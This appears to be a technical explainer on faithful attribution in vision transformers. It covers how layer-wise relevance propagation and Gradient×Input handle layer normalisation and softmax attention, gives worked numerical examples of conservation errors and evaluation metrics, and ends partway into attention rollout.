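# Faithful attribution in vision transformers: layer normalisation, softmax attention and relevance propagation

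## Vision transformers, attribution and relevance propagation

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and mixing information between them through attention, a mechanism that first became common in language models. Attribution methods give each part of the image a share of the credit for a single prediction. People usually view the result as a heatmap and use it to check what a classifier relies on, such as whether the score for "horse" comes from the horse or from something else that often appears in photographs of horses.

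Many attribution methods work backward from the score through the layers to the pixels, and most of their rules were designed for an older type of network. Layer normalisation and softmax attention in the transformer cause problems for those rules. Several groups have proposed repairs, but the groups disagree about what a correct attribution map contains. It therefore matters exactly what the network computes and what a "share" of its score could mean.

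### One image through a ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a Google paper, introduced the vision transformer. Its "Base" model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters and has become a common test case for attribution.

The model divides a 224 × 224 pixel photograph with three colour channels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each containing 16 · 16 · 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear projection turns each patch into a vector of 768 features, called a token. The two counts happen to match in the Base model; the Large model uses 1,024 features. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token because attention alone does not distinguish between patch positions. It also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, whose initial value is learned and does not depend on the image, bringing the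 total to 197 tokens.

The tokens then pass through 12 blocks of the same design. Writing $z_{\ell}$ for all the tokens after block $\ell$, each block computes

$$z'_{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{\ell})) + z'_{\ell}$$

LN is layer normalisation, and MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step at which tokens exchange information. The MLP is a two-layer network that processes each token separately. It has 3,072 hidden neurons and uses the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, where ReLU is $\max(0, z)$. The terms after the plus signs are skip connections, which add the input of each step to its output. The blocks are called pre-norm because normalisation comes before both attention and the MLP.

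After the last block, the model normalises the class token once more, giving a vector $y$. A linear layer then turns $y$ into one score per class, $f_c = w_c \cdot y + b_c$. A softmax can turn these scores into probabilities, but attribution methods usually divide the score itself among the inputs. The score does not depend directly on the final patch tokens, so a patch can contribute to it only by reaching the class token through one of the attention layers.

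Layer normalisation works on one token at a time. For a token with features $x_1, \dots, x_D$, where $D = 768$,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{D}\sum_k x_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{D}\sum_k (x_k - \mu)^2, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x)_j = s_j\,\frac{x_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}} + t_j$$

The scale $s_j$ and the shift $t_j$ are learned, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ are the normalisation statistics. ViT-B/16 performs this calculation 25 times, twice in each block and once at the end. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) write the centring step as an average over the tokens of a sequence. In a ViT the average runs over the features of a single token, but the algebra is the same.

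In an attention head, each token $i$ supplies three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all learned linear functions of the normalised token. In ViT-B/16 each has $D_h = 64$ entries. The head computes

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The first formula, the softmax, makes the attention weights $A_{ij}$ positive and makes each row sum to one, so the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. Every block has twelve heads that do this in parallel, and another linear layer combines their outputs.

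A patch can therefore affect the score by two routes. Its content can travel along the value path, where $v_j$ is multiplied by an attention weight and becomes part of another token. The patch can also change the weights themselves through the query-key path, so that the class token takes more from some patches and less from others. The step from values to outputs is linear and easy to attribute if the weights are held fixed, but otherwise it is a product of two factors that both depend on the image. Most of the disagreement between methods arises from this product.

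### What it means to share out a score

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction among the input features, with one number for each. For an image, the features may be pixels or whole patches. The definition is narrower than "explanation", which would also cover examples, rules and counterfactuals. It leaves many choices open, including the reference point with which most additive methods compare the prediction. This may be an all-zero input, an average image or a blurred copy of the same image. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret unless the rules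 used to produce it are stated.

In the family of methods that matters most here, the number for each feature is its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed to start with the score at the output and hand it back layer by layer, each neuron dividing what it has received among its inputs. This is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Positive relevance marks evidence for the class and negative relevance evidence against it. The central requirement is conservation:

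$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

where $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 holds the pixels. Nothing appears or disappears on the way, so the finished map adds up to the score.

Conservation makes the scale of a map meaningful, since one can say that a patch accounts for a fifth of the score. But it is a weak requirement, because many different maps satisfy it and some of them are nonsense. Bach and colleagues pointed this out with a counterexample. Suppose a score of 2 is the sum of two contributions, 3 and −1. Splitting the score in proportion to their absolute values gives relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, but the second feature appears as evidence in favour even though it lowered the score.

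Biases, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input, also contribute to the score, as do the position embeddings and the initial class token in a ViT. Some relevance belongs to these, so the relevance assigned to pixels alone can sum to less than the score even if the method has no error. To test conservation, Ali and colleagues add up relevance over the embedding vectors that enter the first layer, which already include the position information.

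### Gradient×Input as a propagation rule

The cheapest relevance to compute is Gradient×Input, which needs one ordinary backward pass:

$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear function without a bias, multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly the contribution of each input. For any other function, this method extends the slope at the actual image in a straight line to zero, which may describe a curved function poorly.

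Gradient×Input looks like a different kind of method from LRP, but Ali and colleagues start from the fact that one can write it as an LRP rule. Consider a layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$. Write $d_{ij}$ for the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, and $g_j$ for the slope of the score with respect to output $j$. By the chain rule, the slope of the score with respect to input $i$ is

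$$\sum_j d_{ij}\,g_j$$

Multiply this by $x_i$ and the result is $R(x_i)$. The relevance of an output is $R(y_j) = y_j\,g_j$, so $R(y_j)/y_j$ can stand in for $g_j$:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,d_{ij}}{y_j}\,R(y_j)$$

(with 0/0 counted as zero). As in any LRP rule, each output passes its relevance back to the inputs in certain proportions. These proportions need not add up to one, and this form lets us check whether they do in each layer. In a linear layer without a bias, $d_{ij}$ is the weight $w_{ij}$, so the proportions are $x_i w_{ij}/y_j$. They add up to one, so the layer conserves relevance.

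ReLU causes no problem for relevance propagation either, because an active unit has slope 1 and passes on all its relevance, while an inactive unit has zero output and no relevance to pass on. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) used this to prove that basic LRP and Gradient×Input give the same map for piecewise linear activations when biases are included in the calculation. Some later authors generalised this result and claimed that the two methods are equivalent. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) corrected them, noting that the equivalence holds only for the simplest LRP rule, without a stabiliser, and in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLU and max pooling.

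Gradient×Input does not conserve relevance at a ViT's GELU neurons. When the input is 1, the output is about 0.84 and the slope about 1.08, so Gradient×Input returns 1.08/0.84, or roughly 1.29, times the relevance the neuron received. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by passing relevance unchanged through every function with one input and one output, since the relevance does not have to be divided among several inputs. This rule handles GELU, but layer normalisation and attention are harder because they mix many inputs.

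### The basic rules for a linear layer

Most of the weights in a ViT are in linear layers, where the main LRP rules differ only in how they treat contributions of opposite sign. The output of neuron $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $x_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$.

The epsilon rule is proportional sharing with a safety margin:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

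The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ is needed because large contributions can cancel. If a neuron receives 100 and −99.9, its output is 0.1, and plain proportional sharing would multiply its relevance by 1,000 for the first input and by −999 for the second. The stabiliser keeps these factors bounded but absorbs some relevance, and a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs nearly all of it.

The gamma rule favours positive weights. With $w^+$ for $\max(0, w)$, and the bias counted as one more input in the denominator,

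$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j$$

The rule reduces to proportional sharing at $\gamma = 0$, and negative weights count for less as $\gamma$ grows. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, gives this form of the rule for ReLU networks, whose activations are never negative. The features of a ViT token can be positive or negative, so a positive weight on a negative feature contributes negatively to the neuron.

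The alpha-beta rule sorts the products $x_i w_{ij}$ instead of the weights, which gets round that difficulty. It divides the positive and the negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $(u)^-$ means $\max(-u, 0)$, and each denominator again includes the part of the bias with the matching sign. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), among others, uses this convention. Bach and colleagues described the same rule but wrote the condition as $\alpha + \beta = 1$, with the minus sign inside $\beta$.

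A neuron with two inputs and no bias shows how much the rules differ. Let $x_1 = 1.5$ with weight 2, and $x_2 = 0.5$ with weight −2. The contributions are 3 and −1, so the output is 2. Suppose the neuron's relevance is also 2. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive weight to 4 and leaves the negative weight at −2. The modified contributions are 6 and −1, which sum to 5, so the first input receives 6/5 of the relevance, or 2.4, and the second receives −1/5, or −0.4. The other rules give the following results.

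| Rule | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0$ (here the same as Gradient×Input) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Four of the five rows conserve relevance, but they differ even on whether the second input receives negative relevance. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer any one of these four.

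In practice, people choose a propagation rule by its results. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the epsilon rule works well for text, while the gamma and alpha-beta rules have proved more adequate for images, especially in convolutional layers. Achtibat and colleagues found a similar difference within transformers. Noise from the gradients of deep networks was pronounced in the maps of vision transformers but not visible in those of language models, so they apply the gamma rule to linear layers only in ViTs. When two methods differ both in how they treat attention and in which rule they use for linear layers, either difference could explain a better map.

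Skip connections don't need a separate propagation rule, because adding two vectors is a linear layer in which every weight is 1. Each summand receives relevance in proportion to its size.

### Faithfulness is not localisation

An attribution map can be judged on its faithfulness or its localisation. Faithfulness is how well the map matches what the model's output depends on. Localisation is how well the highlighted area matches the object as a human annotator outlined it. The two are easy to confuse, because a map that neatly covers the dog in a picture of a dog looks right.

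*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) is the standard warning that models with similar accuracy can rely on different parts of an image. It compared a deep network with a Fisher-vector model, an older and shallower kind of classifier that uses statistics of small image regions. On Pascal VOC photographs, the two had similar average precision for the class "boat", at 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher-vector model. LRP maps placed most of the relevance on the boat for the deep network, but on the water below it for the Fisher-vector model. For the class "horse", almost all the Fisher-vector model's relevance lay on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the picture.

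*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) took the boat case further, reporting that in some pictures the parts of boats below the horizon received negative relevance because the hull covered water that would otherwise have counted as evidence. If that is how the model works, a faithful map places its positive relevance outside the boat. Any score that rewards relevance inside the boat's outline will rate this map poorly and give a higher rating to a method that highlights the hull, even though that method misdescribes the model. A program that traced the outlines of boats without consulting the classifier would receive a perfect score.

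The evidence about the water comes from LRP itself, so the case is a little circular, though it isn't baseless. *Analyzing Classifiers* also tested the Fisher-vector model's LRP scores by disturbing image regions in order of relevance, and that order was more informative than random ones. The paper also predicted that the model would do much worse on boats out of the water, which can be checked without a heatmap. The distinction between faithfulness and localisation requires only that a model could rely on the water in this way.

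Localisation is informative when there is independent reason to think that a model uses the object. It is often reasonable to guess that a strong classifier does so on ordinary photographs, but this is not certain.

### How researchers score a map

Nobody has a set of true explanations to compare against, so faithfulness tests alter the image and measure how the class score changes. Pixel flipping, also known as deletion, removes pixels or patches from most to least relevant and records how fast the class score falls. A faster fall counts as more faithful. Papers reduce the resulting curve to a number in different ways. *Playing the Network Backward* reports the area under the curve for the first 5% and 20% of removals, where lower is better. Achtibat and colleagues report the area between the curves for least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first removal, where higher is better.

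Leave-one-out measures how much the score drops when a single feature, token or patch is removed and everything else stays the same. If a ReLU follows the two-input neuron from the table, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0, an effect of 2. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 2 to 3, an effect of −1. The effects add up to 1, but the original output was 2, so leave-one-out does not conserve the output.

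Shapley values, from game theory, fix this by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. For the same neuron they are 2.5 and −0.5, which do add up to 2. With 196 patches there are about $10^{59}$ subsets, so people use sampled Shapley values, which are estimated from a limited number of random removals. All of these tests have to replace what they remove with something, such as grey, a blur or a guess at the background, and the choice can affect the result.

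Localisation measures require an object mask, which is a human-made outline of the object. The Pointing Game counts how often the most relevant point of a map falls inside the mask. Another measure, the share of relevance inside the object mask, uses the whole map.

The conservation ratio is the sum of all relevance at the input divided by the class score. It equals 1 when a method has conserved relevance exactly. A ratio far from 1 means that relevance was lost or gained somewhere between the score and the input. Investigators can find where by comparing the relevance entering and leaving each layer.

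## Why layer normalisation and softmax attention break conservation

Gradient×Input conserves relevance in a bias-free linear layer and at a ReLU, and convolutional networks consist mostly of such parts. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that a network built from convolutions, pooling, skip connections and piecewise linear activations conserves the score as long as the biases receive relevance too. Their result also covers batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks. Batch normalisation divides by a standard deviation that was fixed during training, so at test time it is a linear layer with a bias.

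Layer normalisation computes its statistics from each token, and softmax attention computes its mixing weights from the image. Both operations therefore multiply or divide features by a factor that also depends on the input. The derivative includes both dependencies, so relevance scores computed from it do not sum to the correct total.

### What the sum of a Gradient×Input map measures

Multiply all the inputs of a function by a common factor $c$. By the chain rule,

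$$\frac{d}{dc}\,f(cx)\,\Big|_{c=1} = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side is the total relevance that Gradient×Input assigns. This total is therefore the rate at which the output grows when the whole input is scaled up, and it equals the output only if the output grows in proportion to the input.

A linear function without a bias grows in proportion to $c$. A product of two such functions grows with $c^2$, so its total is twice the output. A quotient of two such functions doesn't change, because $c$ cancels, so its total is zero. Mehri and colleagues prove the results for products and quotients in a more general form that includes biases.

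Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, illustrate the doubling with a small example from their work on language models. An input of 3 produces a query of 12 (weight 4) and a key of 15 (weight 5), whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180. Gradient×Input gives 3 · (4 · 15 + 12 · 5) = 360, because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key. An earlier lemma in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) shows the same doubling in relevance propagation, where each of the two factors in a matrix product receives the full relevance.

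Layer normalisation behaves like the quotient. Attention is a product, but one of its factors has passed through a softmax, so the conservation error is not a fixed multiple of the output.

### Layer normalisation: the contributions cancel

The learned scale and shift can be left aside, since they act as an ordinary weight and bias after the normalisation. Write $\tilde x_i = x_i - \mu$ for the centred features and $r = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}$ for the denominator, so that $y_j = \tilde x_j / r$. Centring is linear and conserves relevance. The trouble is in the division, where each feature affects output $j$ through $r$ and feature $j$ also affects it directly:

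$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde x_i} = \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbf{1}_{i=j} - \frac{y_i\,y_j}{D}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{i=j}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $\tilde x_i$, using $\tilde x_i / r = y_i$ and summing over $i$ gives

$$\sum_i \tilde x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde x_i} = y_j\left(1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_i y_i^2\right) = y_j\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta + \sigma^2}\right)$$

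The 1 in the bracket comes from the numerator and would return the output in full. The fraction comes from the denominator and takes nearly all of it away again. Since the bracket is the same for every output, the totals before and after the layer obey the second proposition of Ali and colleagues:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta + \sigma^2}\right)\sum_j R(y_j)$$

They write $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ for $\sigma^2$ and $\varepsilon$ for $\delta$, and they call the result a relevance collapse. With a variance of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance remains. This happens because doubling every feature of a token also doubles its mean and standard deviation, which leaves the output unchanged except for the tiny effect of $\delta$.

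For example, a token with three features, $x = (1, 2, 6)$, has mean 3, centred features (−2, −1, 3) and standard deviation $\sqrt{14/3} \approx 2.160$. If $\delta = 0$ and the score is the third normalised feature, the score is 3/2.160 = 1.389.

| Feature | Value | Slope of the score | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.0441 | 0.044 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | −0.0551 | −0.110 |
| $x_3$ | 6 | 0.0110 | 0.066 |
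| Sum | | | 0 |

The third feature also gets less relevance in absolute terms than the second, even though it is the reason the score is high. The score's slope with respect to $x_3$ is small because a normalised value among three features cannot exceed $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$, and 1.389 is already close to that limit. Raising $x_3$ from 6 to 7 increases the score only to 1.397.

So the derivative is correct, but it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that gradient methods in general explain how a slight change would move the prediction, not how the prediction is made up. Edin and colleagues describe how this affects the parts of a network that write into the same token. If one part contributes less, the standard deviation shrinks and the normalisation amplifies the other parts' contributions.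 The gradient includes this compensation and therefore understates the first part's contribution.

*Observable Propagation* (2023) gives the same derivative in geometric form. The gradient of a linear readout of the normalised token is the readout's weight vector with its component along the centred input and its mean removed, then rescaled. This gradient is perpendicular to the centred input, which means that the products sum to zero. The paper also notes that the two projections change the length of the weight vector relatively little. The three-feature example can mislead on this point, because there the projections remove two of only three dimensions. In a token with 768 features, the products still sum to zero, but the individual slopes may change much less.

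A ViT normalises each token over its own features, so the cancellation happens within each token. A patch's score is usually the sum of its features' relevance, and for any route that enters a normalisation layer, this sum is practically zero for each individual patch.

### The normalisation that no skip connection bypasses

If every route ended in a normalisation layer, Gradient×Input would give zero everywhere at patch level. Skip connections prevent this for 24 of the 25 normalisations in ViT-B/16. The attention step of a block computes $z' = z + b$, where the branch output $b$ depends on the tokens only through their normalised versions. Let $g$ be the slope of the score with respect to $z'$. The relevance of $z'$ then has two parts:

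$$z' \cdot g = z \cdot g + b \cdot g$$

The skip connection passes $z \cdot g$ back to the input of the step. The branch passes back a total of zero, because rescaling a token doesn't change $b$. The relevance assigned to the branch output is therefore lost. The same happens at each MLP.

No residual connection bypasses the final normalisation, so the whole class token passes through it before reaching the linear classifier. The class token's relevance just before this normalisation therefore sums to practically zero, whatever the score was. Only the shift $t_j$ and the classifier's bias keep their shares of the relevance. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) describes the same structure in its analysis of training, where the gradient that reaches the last layer's weights in a pre-norm transformer contains the derivative of the final normalisation as a factor.

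One might expect the sum at the input to be zero as well, but it isn't. After the last block, each token equals its initial embedding plus everything that the branches added to it along the way. Its total relevance at that point is zero, either because of the final normalisation (the class token) or because the score doesn't depend on it directly (the patch tokens). The branches return nothing in total, so with $\delta = 0$ the accounts balance only if

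$$\sum R(\text{embedding}) = -\sum R(\text{branch outputs})$$

for every token. If the blocks together push the score up, which is presumably what a trained classifier's blocks do for the class it predicts, then Gradient×Input gives the embeddings a negative total. The sum at the input is not a weakened version of the score, and it can easily have the wrong sign.

### Softmax attention: a covariance is left over

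An attention head takes queries $q_i$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, and we can work out the effect of scaling each one separately. The softmax converts the scores $e_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the head outputs $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.

Attention conserves relevance along the value path. With the attention weights held fixed, the output is linear in the values, so their relevance already adds up to the full relevance of the output.

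The keys and queries add more on top. The derivative of the output with respect to one $e_{ij}$ is

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial e_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)$$

Raising $e_{ij}$ moves the output towards $v_j$ and away from the current average. Each $e_{ij}$ is linear in the key $k_j$, so scaling all the keys scales all the $e_{ij}$ by the same factor. The output then changes at the rate

$$\sum_j e_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\,e_{ij}\,v_j - \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,e_{ij}\Big)\,o_i = \mathrm{Cov}_i(e, v)$$

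This is the covariance between $e_{ij}$ and the values, with the attention weights serving as probabilities. Scaling the query has exactly the same effect on $e_{ij}$, so it contributes the same covariance a second time. Altogether,

$$\sum_j R(v_j) + \sum_j R(k_j) + \sum_i R(q_i) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(e, v) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}$$

This is the first proposition of Ali and colleagues, who write it for a head that uses the tokens themselves as values, since the value matrix is a separate linear layer. They assume that the inputs and the $e_{ij}$ both average to zero. Their derivation doesn't seem to need that assumption, because each surplus term has the mean of one factor subtracted, which is enough to make it a covariance.

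There is little reason to expect the covariance to vanish, because keys and values come from the same tokens. For two tokens it has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = A_1 A_2\,(e_1 - e_2)\,(v_1 - v_2)$$

The surplus is zero if the two tokens match the query equally well or carry the same content, and close to zero if one token receives almost all the attention. It is positive when the head gives more attention to the token whose content raises the score, and negative when it gives more to the other.

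Suppose an attention head has one feature, a query of 1 and two tokens. The first token's key and value are both 2, and the second's are both 0. The softmax gives the tokens weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output, which we take as the score, is 1.76. The first token receives relevance of 1.76 through the value path. The covariance of the keys and values under the attention weights is 0.881 · 0.119 · 2 · 2 = 0.42, which raises the first token's relevance to 2.18. The second token receives none because its key and value are zero. The query receives another 0.42, bringing the total relevance to 2.60, which exceeds the score of 1.76. Setting the first token to zero would lower the output by only 1.76, because both values would then be zero.

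If the query is changed to −1, the weights swap so that the empty token gets the larger one, and the output drops to 0.24. The covariance becomes −0.42. The tokens' relevance sums to −0.18, or −0.60 with the query included. The head still raises the score a little, but its negative relevance makes it look like substantial evidence against the class.

The query-key path can also receive too little relevance. Edin and colleagues rewrite the softmax derivative as a sum over pairs of tokens, in which each term contains the difference between what the two tokens would contribute to the score. If the tokens that get most of the attention carry similar content, these differences almost vanish, and so does the gradient. Their example has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). Suppressing either of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1, an effect they call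 attention self-repair. Suppressing both tokens changes the output. Neighbouring patches of sky or fur often look alike, so a similar effect seems likely in a ViT, although Edin and colleagues tested only language models.

### One split that covers both layers

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, put the two failures into a common form. They write every layer of a ViT as an operator applied to its input, $F(X) = L(X)(X) + B$. The operator $L(X)$ is linear once it is fixed, but the input determines which operator it is. In layer normalisation, $L(X)$ centres each token and divides it by its standard deviation. In attention it mixes the tokens with the current attention weights and applies the value and output projections. By the product rule, the derivative has two terms:

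$$D_X F = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)\,X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

The effective transformation is what the layer does to this particular input, and the operator variation is how that transformation would change if the input changed.

If we multiply both terms by the input, the effective transformation gives $L(X)(X)$, which is the layer's output without its bias. This term conserves relevance automatically, so the whole error comes from the operator variation. The results for the examples so far and the GELU neuron from the section on Gradient×Input are as follows.

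| Layer | Effective transformation (= output) | Operator variation | Gradient×Input total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, $x = (1, 2, 6)$, score $y_3$ | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Attention head, query 1 | 1.76 | 0.84 | 2.60 |
| Attention head, query −1 | 0.24 | −0.84 | −0.60 |
| GELU at input 1 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.08 |

The operator-variation term can also be large when the operator hardly varies. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by $1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The factor stays within 1% of 1, but its slope reaches 10, so near $x = 1$ the variation term can be ten times the effective term. Wróbel and colleagues cite this kind of instability as their reason for dropping the variation term in their method, DAVE. CP-LRP also drops it, by detaching the denominator in layer normalisation and the weights in attention. In attention, however, the term may not be just noise, because it is the only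 one that includes the query-key path.

### What the sums look like in trained models

Ali and colleagues checked their two propositions on two trained transformers. The first classified the sentiment of film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. The second, a Graphormer (a transformer for graphs), recognised handwritten MNIST digits divided into small regions called superpixels. For each example they plotted the model's output against the sum of relevance over the input embeddings. If a method conserves relevance, its points lie on the diagonal.

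CP-LRP's points lay close to the diagonal, with mild deviations that the paper attributes to biases. Gradient×Input's points did not lie close to it, and on MNIST its sums were almost anticorrelated with the output, so digits with a higher score tended to get a lower total. The paper calls this surprising and doesn't explain it. The balance derived above for a pre-norm network with a closing normalisation would predict a pattern like this if the Graphormer shares that layout and its blocks add more relevance when the score is higher. Nobody appears to have tested this.

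Mehri and colleagues measured the gap on seven vision transformers with 100 ImageNet pictures. Unlike the two models above, these were ViTs working on photographs. On average, the sum of Gradient×Input differed from the score by 8.3. Gradient×Input assigns no relevance to the biases, but that does not explain the gap, because FullGrad, a gradient method that does count the biases, was off by 11.0. FullGrad's error fell to 0.0 once the input-dependent factors were held constant in the backward pass, so the missing relevance is due to operator variation.

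### What a broken sum does to a heatmap

The errors derived above differ for each head, layer and image, so they can change the ranking of the patches. Dividing the map by its sum would correct them only if every patch were off by the same factor. A head with a large positive covariance counts for too much and one with a negative covariance for too little; Ali and colleagues warn that heads may be over- or underrepresented. Patches that reach the class token mainly through an overcounted head then look more important than they are.

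Attributions can also add up to the correct total when those for individual heads are wrong. Suppose the two example heads run in parallel, with queries 1 and −1, and the score is the sum of their outputs, 1.76 + 0.24 = 2. Gradient×Input assigns them 2.60 and −0.60, which also add up to 2. The conservation ratio is 1, even though the attribution for each head is off by 0.84. This is a good reason to check conservation at each component and not just at the input.

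In some cases, the order of the patches is affected less than the relevance sums suggest. Ali and colleagues also added the parts of each input back in order of relevance and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On MNIST, where the sums were nearly anticorrelated with the output, Gradient×Input scored 0.942 and CP-LRP 0.948, against 0.324 for a random order. The difference between the two methods was larger on SST-2, where Gradient×Input scored 0.847 and CP-LRP 0.908, against 0.664 for a random order.

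Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found something similar in hierarchical vision transformers, which reduce the number of tokens as the image moves through the network. They applied AttnLRP to five of these models without adding rules for the extra layers. The relevance at the input summed to zero in four models and to about three times the score in the fifth. If the software fails to patch even one normalisation layer, every token's relevance sums to exactly zero, and the program reports no error. The four maps that summed to zero still scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the Pointing Game, because a map can sum to zero and have its peak in the right place, but I would not read too much into those scores.

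The objects in the test pictures are large and centred, and Nishankar and colleagues report that a central blob, identical for every picture, does extremely well on the same test.

A method whose relevance sum is further from the model's score can still rank patches better. On EVA2-S, a small vision transformer, Mehri and colleagues found that the sum missed the score by 1,233 on average for CP-LRP and by 8.9 for Gradient×Input. CP-LRP's error is probably so large because the MLPs in this model multiply two branches together, which doubles relevance in every block, and CP-LRP's two rules don't cover that product. But when the most relevant patches were removed first, CP-LRP got 48.0 and Gradient×Input got 32.3, on a scale where higher is better and a random order gets 21.2.

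Other results from the same model show that the failures can make the ranking much worse. Mehri and colleagues started from a gradient method that holds all the input-dependent factors constant, which scored 71.7 on this deletion test. Restoring only the derivative of attention lowered the score to 65.2, and restoring only that of layer normalisation lowered it to 49.9. Restoring both gave 61.2, better than restoring normalisation alone. The two errors may partly offset each other, since normalisation removes relevance and attention often adds it.

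## Attribution by following attention weights

The conservation errors in layer normalisation and attention both come from taking derivatives, so one response is to avoid derivatives and use the attention weights instead. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so the attention matrices should show where the image evidence moved. The forward pass already computes these matrices, and the method needs no backward rule for normalisation.

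Attention weights are also easy to read, because each row looks like a list of shares. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) count this "self-explanation" among the reasons attention-based models have succeeded, but they also found that a slight change to the image can move a ViT's attention to the wrong region. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that attention is suited to explanation because it explicitly models how tokens depend on each other, provided one filters out the uninformative heads.

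The simplest map of this kind takes the class token's row of attention weights in the last block and averages it over the heads. But by the last block, the token at a patch position has taken in content from other patches in eleven earlier blocks, so a high weight on it may reflect content from elsewhere in the picture.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace these mixtures back to the input. The paper studied a language model, a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model's attention was almost uniform above the third layer, presumably because the deeper tokens all carried similar information.

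Let $W_\ell$ be the attention matrix of block $\ell$, averaged over the heads. The skip connection adds each token to what attention delivers, which turns $W_\ell$ into $W_\ell + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again, and multiplying the matrices of all blocks gives the rollout:

$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1$$

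The map is the class token's row of the product. Each entry sums the weights of all paths from an input token to the class token, and a path's weight is found by multiplying the weights along it.

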